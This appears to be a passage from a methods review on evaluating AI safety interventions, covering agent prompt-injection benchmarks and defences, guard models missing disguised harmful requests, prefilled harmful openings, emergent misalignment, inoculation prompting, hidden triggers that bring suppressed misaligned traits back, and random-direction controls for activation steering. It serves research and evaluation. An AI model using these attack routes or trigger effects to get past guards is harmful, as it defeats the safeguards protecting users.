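A precise intervention should change the model's outputs on harmful prompts, while any change on ordinary prompts should be near the noise floor. With an inert intervention, the change is near the noise floor on both. If the outputs change by similar amounts above the noise floor on both, the intervention is not selective, even if the benchmark scores look steady.

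Average KL can mislead in this comparison because the number of tokens that change also depends on how the divergence is spread across them. For example, two sets of answers might each be 100 tokens long. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.001. In the second, a single token has a KL of 0.1 and the rest have zero. Both average 0.001, but the chance that a token changes grows roughly with the square root of its KL, so the first set should have about ten times as many changed tokens.

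Felicio found a milder version of this in real text. On school mathematics, where most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, a given KL corresponded to about half as many changed tokens as on ordinary prose. When Felicio compared two compressed versions of a model on the same text, KL was higher for the version that had changed more tokens in all but 0.2% of pairs. When the texts differed, ranking by KL was wrong for 8.1% of pairs, and ranking by total variation was wrong for 0.7%. Total variation or a direct count of changed tokens is therefore better for comparing harmful prompts with ordinary ones.

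On harmful prompts, the change is often concentrated at the start of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their base models at each token of harmful answers to harmful requests. In both the Llama and Gemma families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. The opening matters because the rest of the answer tends to follow from it. The base version of Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the harmful requests harmfully, but starting its answers with a refusal phrase cut that to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

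An average over a whole answer can hide such a change. If KL is 2 at each of the first five tokens of a 300-token answer and 0.01 at the rest, the average is only 0.04. The evaluator should therefore report the first few positions separately, for harmful and for harmless prompts. Measuring the first position requires only the prompt, and it shows whether the model has become more likely to open with a refusal. If that probability also rises on harmless prompts, over-refusal may be increasing before the benchmark shows it.

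A method that changes only the first few tokens of an answer can have a large target effect on a standard test and a much smaller one under attack. When Qi and colleagues began safety-trained models' answers with harmful text, the share of harmful answers rose from almost none to more than 50% as they supplied more tokens.

### How the test set-up can change the verdicts

Even when reruns are identical, the result can depend on an arbitrary detail of the test. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, looked for such effects in agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They studied what they call content-free state, meaning details of a run that carry no information about the agent, the attack or the defence. Their main benchmark, Agent Security Bench, has 400 cases, each of which gives the agent an attacker's tool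 alongside its ordinary ones and tests whether the attack succeeds.

One such detail is the hash seed, a number Python normally draws at random when a program starts. In this benchmark, the seed affects the order in which the agent sees its tools. With the same seed on the same server, reruns gave identical verdicts for all seven open-weight agents, so the noise floor was zero. Changing only the seed altered up to 17% of an agent's verdicts. Attack success changed by at most 5 percentage points, because many of the changed verdicts cancelled out. For Gemma-3-27B, 7.0% of the verdicts differed between two seeds, but attack success was 8.2% with both.

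Fixing the tool order makes the results repeatable but can bias them. All the attackers' tools have names that begin with a capital letter, so sorting the list puts them first. With a sorted list, 193 of the 400 attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded, compared with 118 when the list was in reverse order. Bounite and Iklassov could not isolate the effect of the seed on two commercial models, which they could reach only through the providers' servers, because identical reruns changed 13.8% of the verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

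This matters most for defences with small effects. The sandwich defence repeats the user's task after every tool result, to keep the agent from following an attacker's instructions. Bounite and Iklassov estimated its effect on Llama-3.1-8B in several ways:

| Comparison | Change in attack success, in points |
|---|---|
| One run with and one without the defence, first seed | −4.5 |
| The same comparison, second seed | −1.8 |
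| Six runs with and six without, using different tool orders | −3.2 |
| Eight pairs of runs with matched tool orders | −4.6 |
| Eight new matched pairs, with the analysis fixed in advance | −4.8 |

If two evaluators each used a single pair of runs, one might report a useful defence and the other an almost inert one. Neither estimate would have been convincing, because two undefended runs could differ by as much as 5 points. The matched runs were more informative because each pair gave the agent its tools in the same order with and without the defence, which largely removed the effect of the order. In the unmatched comparison, the undefended runs happened to have tool orders under which attacks succeeded 1.6 points less often even without the defence, which made the defence look weaker.

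In the last experiment, attack success was lower with the sandwich defence in all eight pairs. If the defence did nothing, all eight differences would fall in the same direction with probability 2/2⁸, or 0.008. Correcting for the two agents tested gives p = 0.016. The same test on Qwen3.5-9B gave a difference of +0.3 points, which could easily have been chance. The defence therefore has a small but real effect on one agent, and there is no evidence that it helps the other.

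Bounite and Iklassov also used a stricter test, which credits a defence only if its effect is larger than the seed could have produced by changing every affected verdict in the same direction. The seed changed 59 verdicts without the sandwich defence and 44 with it, so the effect would have had to exceed 103/400, or 25.8 points. This test suits cases where someone could have picked a favourable seed, but it can't confirm an effect of 5 points, so a defence that fails it may still have an effect.

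Small effects are common in this benchmark. Its developers reported 39 effects of three defences, each as a single figure, with a median size of 2.75 points. Of these effects, 32 were 5 points or smaller. Changing only the seed could produce a 5-point difference in Bounite and Iklassov's runs, although those runs used different models.

### When a failed run counts as a safe one

The scoring rules can also create an effect or hide one. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as failed even if the agent never received the request. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the software rejected all 400 requests because of a formatting problem, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%.

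When only some requests fail, the mistake is harder to notice. A defence that puts markers around the user's task made the agent Mistral-Nemo-12B easier to attack. Attack success looked almost unchanged, at 30.0% with the defence and 30.5% without it, because the software had rejected 71 of the defended agent's 400 requests. Among the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, attack success rose from 30.3% to 35.6% with the defence.

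Some attacks fail because the agent stops doing anything. Another defence, a warning placed around the task, cut attack success on the same agent by about 26 percentage points. In 76 of the 110 attacks it stopped, the agent used no tools. The agent used a tool in 94.6% of cases without the warning and 40.8% with it. The warning did have some protective effect, because attack success also fell from 32.8% to 11.9% in the cases where the agent used a tool. An evaluation should therefore report how often the agent used a tool and how many runs failed for technical reasons, as well as the attack success rate.

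### Separating a guard's blocks from the model's refusals

Even a genuine refusal may not come from the intervention being tested. Many systems have a guard, a separate model that screens requests before they reach the main model. Either model can refuse, and published results usually report their combined refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *0%, 45%, or 99%*.

Their method needs no new runs. When a guard blocks a request, the system returns a fixed refusal message and never consults the main model. A refusal therefore comes from one or the other, never both. The evaluator counts the guard's blocks by searching for the exact message and uses a judge model to find refusals among the remaining answers. The guard's share is then

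share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals).

The match has to be exact, because a search for similar wording would credit the guard with some of the model's own refusals.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues applied this to one guard that reads only text, with 100 harmful requests in each test. They varied what the guard could read:

| What the guard could read | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
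|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing of the request, which arrived through another channel | 0 | All | 0% |
| The request as the attacker disguised it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can create the conditions in the top two rows. The condition in the bottom row can occur only in a test, because a deployed guard never receives the plain version of a disguised request. Evaluators may create this condition by accident, since benchmarks often store the original request and its disguised version in the same record. Giving the guard the plain request lowered attack success from 25–48% to 1%, which a reader could easily mistake for better detection.

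The total number of refusals may not show whether an intervention caused them. On one model, with requests arriving outside the text, Zhang, Guan and colleagues counted 100 refusals in 100 responses when they used a guard that could read that channel, and the guard had produced 99 of them. With a text-only guard they still counted 91 refusals, though the guard had produced none of them.

The guard's share measures attribution, not harm prevented, because a guard may block requests that the model would have refused anyway. A system whose guard does nothing may also still be safe because of the model's own training. To measure what the guard adds, evaluators have to run the same requests without it. When the guard read the disguised requests, it blocked 28 to 30 of every 100, but attack success fell by only 9 to 20 percentage points, so many of the blocked requests would evidently not have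 led to a harmful answer. With the plain requests, attack success fell by 38 to 59 points, so the unrealistic test overstated the benefit by a factor of three to six.

### Filters behind a provider that already refuses

The same question arises when a developer adds a filter to a commercial model whose provider already refuses some requests. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested biology assistants on prompts that included 47 matched sets of questions. Each set contained a dual-use question, which could help with research or misuse, and a harmless one on the same topic. Mahato defined selectivity as the share of dual-use questions on which the system intervened minus the share of harmless ones. A system that refuses everything therefore scores zero, as does one that answers everything.

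A filter can act only on what the provider lets through, so total selectivity splits exactly into two parts:

S = S(provider) + ΔS(filter).

With Claude Opus 4.5, the provider refused all 47 dual-use questions and 21 of the 47 harmless ones. Those refusals alone gave a selectivity of 100% − 44.7% = +55.3 points. Adding a filter that looked for certain features in the text changed this by 0.0 points, while adding an AI moderator lowered it by 4.3 points because the system intervened on two more harmless questions. All the moderator's valid verdicts on this model were "allow", so the extra interventions must have come from malformed outputs, which the study counted as interventions.

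Both combinations passed the study's main test, which Mahato had fixed in advance. The final figures alone, +55.3 and +51.1, would have made both filters look like effective safeguards, but comparison with the provider-only baseline showed that neither had contributed anything. That doesn't mean the filters would be useless elsewhere, because no dual-use question reached them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the provider's refusals had no selectivity, the same filters added 2.1 and 6.4 points, too little to rule out chance.

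Mahato repeated the test on Opus with 104 new pairs. The provider's refusals alone gave +58.7 points of selectivity. Adding the text filter caught three more of the questions that called for refusal and no more harmless ones, raising the total to +61.5. Adding the moderator instead led to 11 more interventions on harmless questions and none on the others, lowering the total to +48.1. Neither combination met the study's limit on interventions on harmless questions, an upper confidence bound of 20%, because the provider alone had refused 31 of the 104. An added filter can't undo a provider's refusal, so the whole system's over-refusal rate can't be lower than the provider's.

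### Floor effects

The filters on Opus could not show a benefit because the provider had already refused every dual-use question. This is a floor effect, in which harmful compliance is so low before the intervention that it can hardly fall further. A method that does nothing and a very good one will then get nearly the same score.

Suppose an unmodified model complies with 5 of 500 harmful prompts. A perfect intervention would stop all five and improve the score by one percentage point. If the intervention did nothing and five verdicts changed at random, all five would change in the same direction with probability 2/2⁵, or about 0.06, so even the perfect result would not be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

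Current models often give so few harmful responses that an intervention has little room to reduce them. In the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that, without a system prompt, the model gave harmless responses to 99.95% of single harmful requests about child safety, 98.80% of risky requests about suicide and self-harm, and 97.10% of those about disordered eating. Longer conversations leave more room for improvement. On suicide and self-harm, Sonnet 5 responded appropriately throughout in 63% of the longer test conversations, and the other Claude models scored between 54% and 74%. But the margins of error were 9 to 14 percentage points, so a test of that size would miss a small effect.

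Switching to a model that complies with more harmful requests can also make a guard's effect measurable. In one of Zhang, Guan and colleagues' tests, the main model without any guard gave harmful answers to only 3% to 6% of the requests, too few for attack success to show which guards worked. They repeated the test on Pixtral-12B, which complied with 60% of the requests that arrived outside the text. A guard that could read those requests lowered the rate to 2%, while two text-only guards left it at 59% and 61%. Every results table should include the undefended rate, because without it readers can't tell whether a low figure reflects the guard or the model.

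When a model already refuses nearly every harmful request, testing it on harmless requests may show what has changed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a version from each stage of its safety and skills training, on requests written in disguised characters. The earliest version refused 99% of harmful requests and the latest refused 94%, a difference of five requests that could have been chance. Refusals of harmless requests in the same disguise fell from 79% to 48%. The model had become much better at telling the two kinds of request apart, but on the harmful requests alone, the later training looked inert or slightly damaging.

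## Placebo prompts and sham training runs

An intervention can change a model's scores for reasons unrelated to its content. Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026) found a clear example outside safety in *Right Tool, Right Job*. They trained a small language model on French text alone and tested whether vocabulary hints would help it with English benchmarks. Putting relevant French–English word pairs before each question raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 2.33 points, but the same number of unrelated word pairs raised it by 2.60 points. Even pairs that matched an English word with itself, and so translated nothing, raised it by 1.60 points.

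The relevant hints did 0.27 points worse than the unrelated ones, so there is no sign that the translations helped. An earlier comparison had suggested gains of 5 to 9 points, partly because the runs with hints used a French answer format and those without used an English one.

### Real minus placebo

The unrelated word pairs are a placebo, meaning a comparison condition that matches the real intervention in form, length or size but lacks its content. The equivalent for training is a sham run, which follows the same procedure with data that should not produce the target effect. If Y is a score such as the harmful compliance rate, the effect of the active ingredient is

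(Y_real − Y_none) − (Y_placebo − Y_none) = Y_real − Y_placebo.

Suppose a safety prompt lowers harmful compliance from 20% to 6%, and a prompt of equal length about cooking lowers it to 15%. The safety content accounts for only 9 of the 14 points of reduction. The same subtraction works for side effects. If over-refusal rises from 8% to 12% with the safety prompt and to 11% with the cooking prompt, the safety content accounts for one of the four extra points.

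A control can also increase the estimated effect of an intervention. If further training on harmless data raises harmful compliance from 20% to 26%, and safety training lowers it from 20% to 6%, the estimated effect of the safety training is 20 percentage points, not 14.

The evaluator still needs the untreated model's scores, because a method could beat a harmful placebo and be no better than no intervention. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, therefore tests first whether a method beats the untreated model, and then whether it beats the method's placebo. If it beats only the untreated model, İşcan attributes the gain to the method's form.

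The difference between the real prompt and the placebo needs its own confidence interval, calculated from the same test prompts under both conditions. Suppose the real prompt lowers harmful compliance by 5 points, with an interval from 1 to 9, and the placebo lowers it by 3, with an interval from −1 to 7. Only the real prompt's effect is statistically significant, but the two effects differ by just 2 points, which could easily be chance.

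### What each control rules out

| Control | What it shares with the real intervention | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant prompt of equal length | Position and length of the added text | Any extra text changes the answers |
| Paraphrase | Share of the words changed | Any rewording changes the answers |
| Training on harmless data | Procedure and number of steps | Any further training has this effect |
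| Shuffled labels | The same examples and labels, wrongly paired | The format and vocabulary of the data are enough |
| Random forget set | Unlearning algorithm and amount of text | Unlearning anything lowers the score |
| Random weight noise | Size of the change in the weights | Any change of this size lowers the score |

A paraphrase is a suitable placebo for experiments that edit a request. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam cases and found that switching the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers. Rewording a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone does not show that the model is sensitive to gender. For a closer match, they have a language model write a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens as the real edit. They then measure how far each edit moves the model's answer probabilities,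 subtract the paraphrase's effect from the real edit's for every case, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

With such controls, only 5 of 120 tests were significant on a benchmark where models had appeared sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. The method did detect a small gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so the control does not erase every effect. A paraphrase of a safety prompt has a different purpose. It keeps the content meant to produce the effect, so the effect should survive the rewording.

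Sham training matters because even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on harmless requests that it had been inclined to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. After 1,000 steps, it responded to 94% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase. The figure was 4% after the same number of steps on ordinary harmless data, and 16% when they had only reworded the requests. Further training and rewording therefore explain little of the increase, which is 78 percentage points when measured against the reworded data.

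Shuffled labels test whether a model has learned the connection between inputs and labels. For a safety filter, the evaluator trains a second filter on the same prompts but assigns the labels "harmful" and "harmless" at random, in the same proportions. If both filters block the same share of harmful prompts, the original filter has learned nothing useful from its labels.

İşcan used a similar control to test whether small code-writing models benefit from information about their errors. İşcan trained one adapter on tasks paired with the right errors and a placebo adapter on tasks paired with the wrong ones. The models solved 8 tasks with the real adapter, 8 with no adapter and 10 with the placebo. When the error information was in the prompt instead, they solved 10 of 40 hard tasks with it and 12 with a placebo that had the same layout but no useful content. İşcan found no evidence that the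 error content helped, but cautions that these small samples do not show that the real and placebo versions are equivalent.

For unlearning, the evaluator runs the same algorithm on a random set of other documents of the same size, then tests the model on the original forget set. Suppose unlearning a set of hazardous biology papers lowers accuracy on related questions from 64% to 30%, and unlearning random papers lowers it to 50%. Only 20 points of the 34-point drop are specific to the chosen papers. The random papers should come from a neighbouring field, because a comparison with unrelated text, such as cookery books, would not show whether the algorithm had removed hazardous knowledge or biology in general.

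Adding random noise to a model's weights shows how much apparent safety comes from damage, because noise has no safety content but can still lower a harmfulness score. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on data that was 10% harmful and then added random noise to its weights. The more noise they added, the fewer harmful answers the model gave, but its accuracy on the task it had just learned also fell, to 0.7% at the highest noise level.

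To match the noise to a real intervention, the evaluator draws a random matrix G for each layer and scales it to

N = G × ‖ΔW‖ / ‖G‖,

where ΔW is the change that the intervention made to that layer. Adding N to the original weights moves them as far as the intervention did, but in a random direction. Several draws are better than one, because a single draw may be unusually harmful or harmless. The counterpart for activation steering is a random direction of equal length.

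### Chosen neurons and random neurons

Some methods train only the part of a model that supposedly controls refusal. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched three models for a small set of neurons that could produce refusals by itself, and found sets containing less than 1% of the model. It then gave the models safety training that changed only those neurons. As a control, it trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons instead. The table gives attack success rates (%) on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The results after training are averages over four runs.

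| | Before training | Random neurons | Chosen neurons | Chosen minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3 | 20.3 | 5.5 | −14.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.0 | 19.8 | 11.3 | −8.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6 | 12.6 | 5.4 | −7.2 |

On Llama, training the chosen neurons lowered attack success by 45 points, but training random ones lowered it by 30. So two thirds of the improvement did not depend on choosing the right neurons. The choice accounts for the other 15 points, which is still substantial.

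The published confidence intervals for all three differences exclude zero, but they account only for variation from the choice of test prompts. Results also varied considerably between training runs. Based on that variation, the standard error of Mistral's 7.2-point difference is about 3.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

The advantage also depended on the training objective. In a separate comparison, Yu and colleagues trained the models to prefer safe answers over harmful ones. On Qwen, training either the chosen neurons or random ones lowered attack success on HarmBench to zero, but training the chosen neurons caused more over-refusal (17.6% against 8.0%). On Mistral, training random neurons lowered attack success only from 39.6% to 37.7%, while training the chosen neurons lowered it to 7.6%. The Mistral model with random neurons trained, whose attack success barely changed,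 had a lower over-refusal rate (2.0% against 5.6%) and slightly better scores on all three utility benchmarks.

### Inoculation prompting

Training data can teach a model an unwanted trait along with a wanted one. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a prompt asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples and trains as usual. If the method works, the model does not show the unwanted trait once the prompt is removed.

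*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) first demonstrated this by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in all-caps Spanish. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals.

They then applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may give dangerous advice in conversations that have nothing to do with code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour. The models still wrote insecure code, which shows that the training had worked and that the prompt had limited how far its effects spread.

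Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt already makes the model expect bad behaviour, so the examples are less surprising and training has less reason to change the model in general. But perhaps any added prompt would have helped, simply by making the training examples look different from the test questions. They compared four prompts to find out:

| Prompt during training | Content | Less misalignment? |
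|---|---|---|
| General | The assistant is malicious and evil | Yes |
| Specific | The assistant writes code, often with a subtle error, and is otherwise helpful and honest | Yes |
| Placebo | The assistant writes code, which users often request, and is otherwise helpful and honest | No |
| Trigger | A meaningless marker | No |

The placebo prompt has nearly the same length and wording as the specific prompt. For each prompt, Tan and colleagues trained three models and collected 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. Only the prompts that described the bad behaviour reduced misalignment, so a difference in format can't explain the result.

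A prompt that works in one experiment can be close to a placebo in another. Tan and colleagues also trained a model to misbehave only when a secret marker appeared in the request, and the malicious-assistant prompt was much less effective in that case. A prompt describing an assistant that is evil only when it sees an unusual token worked well, even though it did not name the marker.

The choice of placebo also affects the conclusion. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers that a copy of the model had produced while instructed to love owls. After training, the model named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. A training prompt about loving owls prevented the increase, and so did one about hating owls, but one about loving birds did not. The mention of owls therefore seems to have been what prevented it. If the bird prompt had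 been the only placebo, the results would have suggested that the prompt has to describe the trait.

Models trained on the same data without inoculation also served as a control for side effects. Like the inoculated models, they did somewhat worse than the original GPT-4.1 on knowledge benchmarks, so the loss came from the fine-tuning, not from the prompt.

### Suppressed traits can return

A model that behaves well when tested without the inoculation prompt may still have the trait. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring misalignment back. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this more widely on eight GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the malicious-assistant prompt. Harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also made these models misbehave.

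The same instructions caused no misalignment in the original GPT-4.1, or in models trained to give secure code in response to the same requests, so neither the instructions nor training on code can explain the result alone. But the secure-code models were trained without an inoculation prompt, so they differed from the inoculated models in both the code and the prompt. A model trained on secure code with the malicious-assistant prompt would show what the prompt does by itself.

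In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the format of those 90 examples. They then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven gave that name in at most 1% of answers without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%, far higher than without inoculation. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under very similar wording, so the risk depends on the prompt.

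*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) studied which prompts bring a trait back. Inoculated versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the malicious-assistant prompt. That prompt openly asks for bad behaviour, but less direct prompts, such as ones about unusual tips, also raised the rate.

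Researchers compared the model's internal activations under each test prompt with its average activations on the inoculated training examples. The closer the match, the more misalignment the prompt tended to cause, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Similarity between the texts of the prompts gave a correlation of 0.67. On a larger model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51. These are only correlations, but an evaluator could use activations to find prompts worth testing even when their text looks harmless.

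Training a model on its own answers may reduce the misalignment that remains after inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. Under that prompt, the trained model was misaligned about 22% of the time when another model had written the wrong answers, and about 12% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, the related harmless prompts they tried caused no misalignment. The same approach helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

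### Whether any fixed prompt would have this effect

A sceptic might object that any fixed training prompt makes a trait conditional on that prompt, so inoculation only teaches the model when to show the trait. Tan and colleagues partly agree. They suggest that inoculated models may learn to express the trait only when a contextual trigger is present.

But a fixed prompt is not enough. The placebo and the meaningless marker appeared in every training example, and the models were still misaligned without them. Tan and colleagues also varied what the prompt meant to the model. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob", then trained it on more German answers. The model still spoke Spanish as Bob if these examples began with "You are Alice", but it spoke German even as Bob if they began with "You are a helpful assistant". The Alice prompt also failed to contain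 the German when they skipped the first stage, so it worked only because the model had learned to associate Alice with German.

A fixed prompt is not necessary either. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that had been requested for various educational reasons. These models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test question had a similar educational framing, and almost never otherwise. Models trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers to either kind of question. GPT-4o showed little of this effect.

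The problem can also occur without any such framing. After GPT-4o was trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. That rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings.

The objection therefore misidentifies the cause of a real risk. Whether a trait becomes conditional depends on what the model associates with it, and both the prompt and the format of the training data can act as triggers. An evaluation of inoculation prompting should include the original training prompt, reworded and opposite versions of it, and questions in the format of the training data. The sham-trained model should answer the same questions, because some prompts may cause bad behaviour in any model.

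### When a control model refuses everything

A control is useful only if its result could depend on whether the hypothesis is true. Wang, Hu and colleagues believed their harmless training data weakened safety because it taught the model to answer requests it had been inclined to refuse. If so, training the model to refuse the same requests should leave its safety intact. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 requests, changing only the responses the model learned to give.

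| Responses used in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1% | 3.0% |
| Ordinary helpful answers | 94% | 3.5% |
| One fixed refusal | 0% | 100% |
| 154 different refusals | 0% | 66.5% |

The model trained on the fixed refusal replied with that same sentence to all 520 harmful requests and all 200 harmless ones. Such a model would score 0% on harmful requests whether or not the hypothesis was correct, so this score matches the prediction but doesn't confirm it. Wang, Hu and colleagues noticed this because they also tested harmless requests, and they describe the question as unresolved.

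Even with 154 different refusals, the model still refused two thirds of the harmless requests. The comparison was also flawed because the helpful answers were all different while the refusals were highly repetitive, so the variety of the responses changed along with their content. Wang, Hu and colleagues suggest writing a different refusal for every request, or mixing in ordinary harmless examples so that the model keeps answering harmless requests. With either version, the evaluator should first check that the control model still answers harmless requests about as often as the original model does.

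## Random-direction controls for activation steering

The usual control for a steering vector is a random vector. If random vectors change the model's behaviour as much as the steering vector does, there is no evidence that the steering vector's direction matters. The strength of the comparison depends on how the evaluator chooses the random vectors and how strongly each one disturbs the model.

### Building a steering vector

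In contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common steering method, the developer collects pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest. To reduce sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), each pair might contain the same question with an answer that corrects the user and an answer that agrees. The model reads both texts, and the developer records its activations at the last token in one layer. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, subtract one set of activations from the other for each pair i, average over all n pairs, and scale the result to length 1:

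dᵢ = h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻),  d̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ,  v = d̄ / ‖d̄‖.

Averaging mostly cancels accidental differences within single pairs and keeps what the pairs have in common. While the model writes its answer, the program adds the vector to the activations at that layer:

h′ = h + cv.

The coefficient c sets the strength, and a negative c steers the other way.

The texts don't have to come in pairs. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) obtained a refusal direction by averaging activations over 416 harmful requests and subtracting the average over 512 harmless ones. They also found that activation vectors grow longer in later layers, so the same coefficient c produces a larger relative change early in the model than near the end. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) therefore reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation's length at that layer.

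### Controls from weakest to strongest

The simplest control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, made by drawing each entry from a normal distribution and rescaling the result. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such a vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. This control tests whether adding any vector of that length would change the behaviour. The test is easy to pass, because adding a vector in many directions hardly affects a model's output.

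A stricter control picks random directions from the subspace where activations vary most. Luo and colleagues do this by randomly mixing the eight directions with the most variation. If these mixtures work as well as the steering vector, the vector's effect may come from pushing activations along any direction in which they vary a lot.

Shuffled labels test the construction itself. The evaluator keeps the same pairs but flips a coin for each one to decide which text counts as the positive example:

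v_shuffled = (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢdᵢ,

where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The texts, the layer and the averaging stay the same, so only the consistent labelling is lost.

The strictest comparisons also match the controls to the steering vector on KL divergence. The evaluator adjusts each control's coefficient until the control changes the model's next-token predictions as much as the steering vector does on prompts unrelated to the target behaviour. This tests whether any vector that disturbs the model this much would have the same effect, and it can be combined with any of the other controls.

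Steering experiments also benefit from runs that should leave the model unchanged, because if the output changes in those runs, the software is at fault. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) compares each real vector with 32 random vectors, one vector made from a mismatched operation, and four of these no-change runs. One adds a vector of zeros, and another replaces the activations with a saved copy of themselves.

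### Why equal length does not mean equal disturbance

For small interventions, Luo and colleagues approximate the disturbance as

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv.

Here κ is the average KL divergence between the original and steered predictions on unrelated prompts. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the predictions change with small movements in each direction, and vᵀFv is the sensitivity along v. Two vectors of equal length have the same c but can differ greatly in vᵀFv.

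Suppose c is 0.5, and the sensitivity is 0.8 along the steering vector and 0.008 along a random one. The steering vector then causes a KL divergence of 0.1, and the random one causes only 0.001. The random vector would have to be ten times as long to disturb the model equally. At equal length, the steering vector could easily outperform the random one because the random one barely affects the model.

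The change in a behaviour score s is roughly c vᵀ∇s, where ∇s points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Solving the first formula for c and substituting gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) × vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv).

Once κ is fixed, only the fraction differs between vectors. It measures how much the behaviour changes for a given amount of general disturbance, which is what we should compare to test specificity. The formulas hold only for small pushes, so Luo and colleagues find each coefficient by measuring the actual KL divergence.

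The same problem affects methods that rotate activations. Vu and Nguyen steer by rotating activations within a plane that contains the refusal direction. When they used random planes instead, rotation had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. But rotation changes only the part of an activation that lies in the plane. In a model with 3,584 dimensions, such as Qwen2.5-7B, a random plane contains on average 2/3,584 of an activation's squared length, which corresponds to about 2.4% of its length. The random rotations may have had little effect on refusal because they changed so little of each activation.

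The result of KL matching depends on which unrelated prompts the evaluator chooses, and some random directions can't be matched. Raj accepted a control if its KL divergence was within 10% of the steering vector's. More than 99% of attempts met this criterion on three models, but only 82% did on Mistral, so the controls accepted there may not be typical random directions.

### SteerCheck's 960 interventions

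Luo and colleagues applied their audit, SteerCheck, to a CAA vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They steered at layer 28 and tested the model on 128 questions, each with two possible answers. They measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers, and the vector raised it by 4.23 on average.

They compared this with 320 random directions, 320 from the main activation subspace and 320 computed from shuffled labels. They used only unrelated prompts to match every direction to a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11, and they fixed the pass criteria before seeing the results.

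| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that matched or beat the steering vector | Corrected p-value | Controls with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0% |
| Main activation subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

The last column shows how often a control pointed in a similar direction to the steering vector. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite.

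If k of B controls do at least as well as the steering vector, the p-value before correction is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

For shuffled labels this is 5/321, or 0.0156, above the study's threshold of 0.01. Given the other two results, the vector would have passed if there had been two such controls instead of four.

The full test, which Luo and colleagues call a gate, also had a second part, meant to catch questions on which steering backfired even when the average effect was good. The vector had to beat each control family on the seventh-smallest of its 128 effects. That effect was −1.5, and the vector failed against all three families. About 97% of the random directions did at least as well. The vector had to pass both parts against every family, so it failed the gate.

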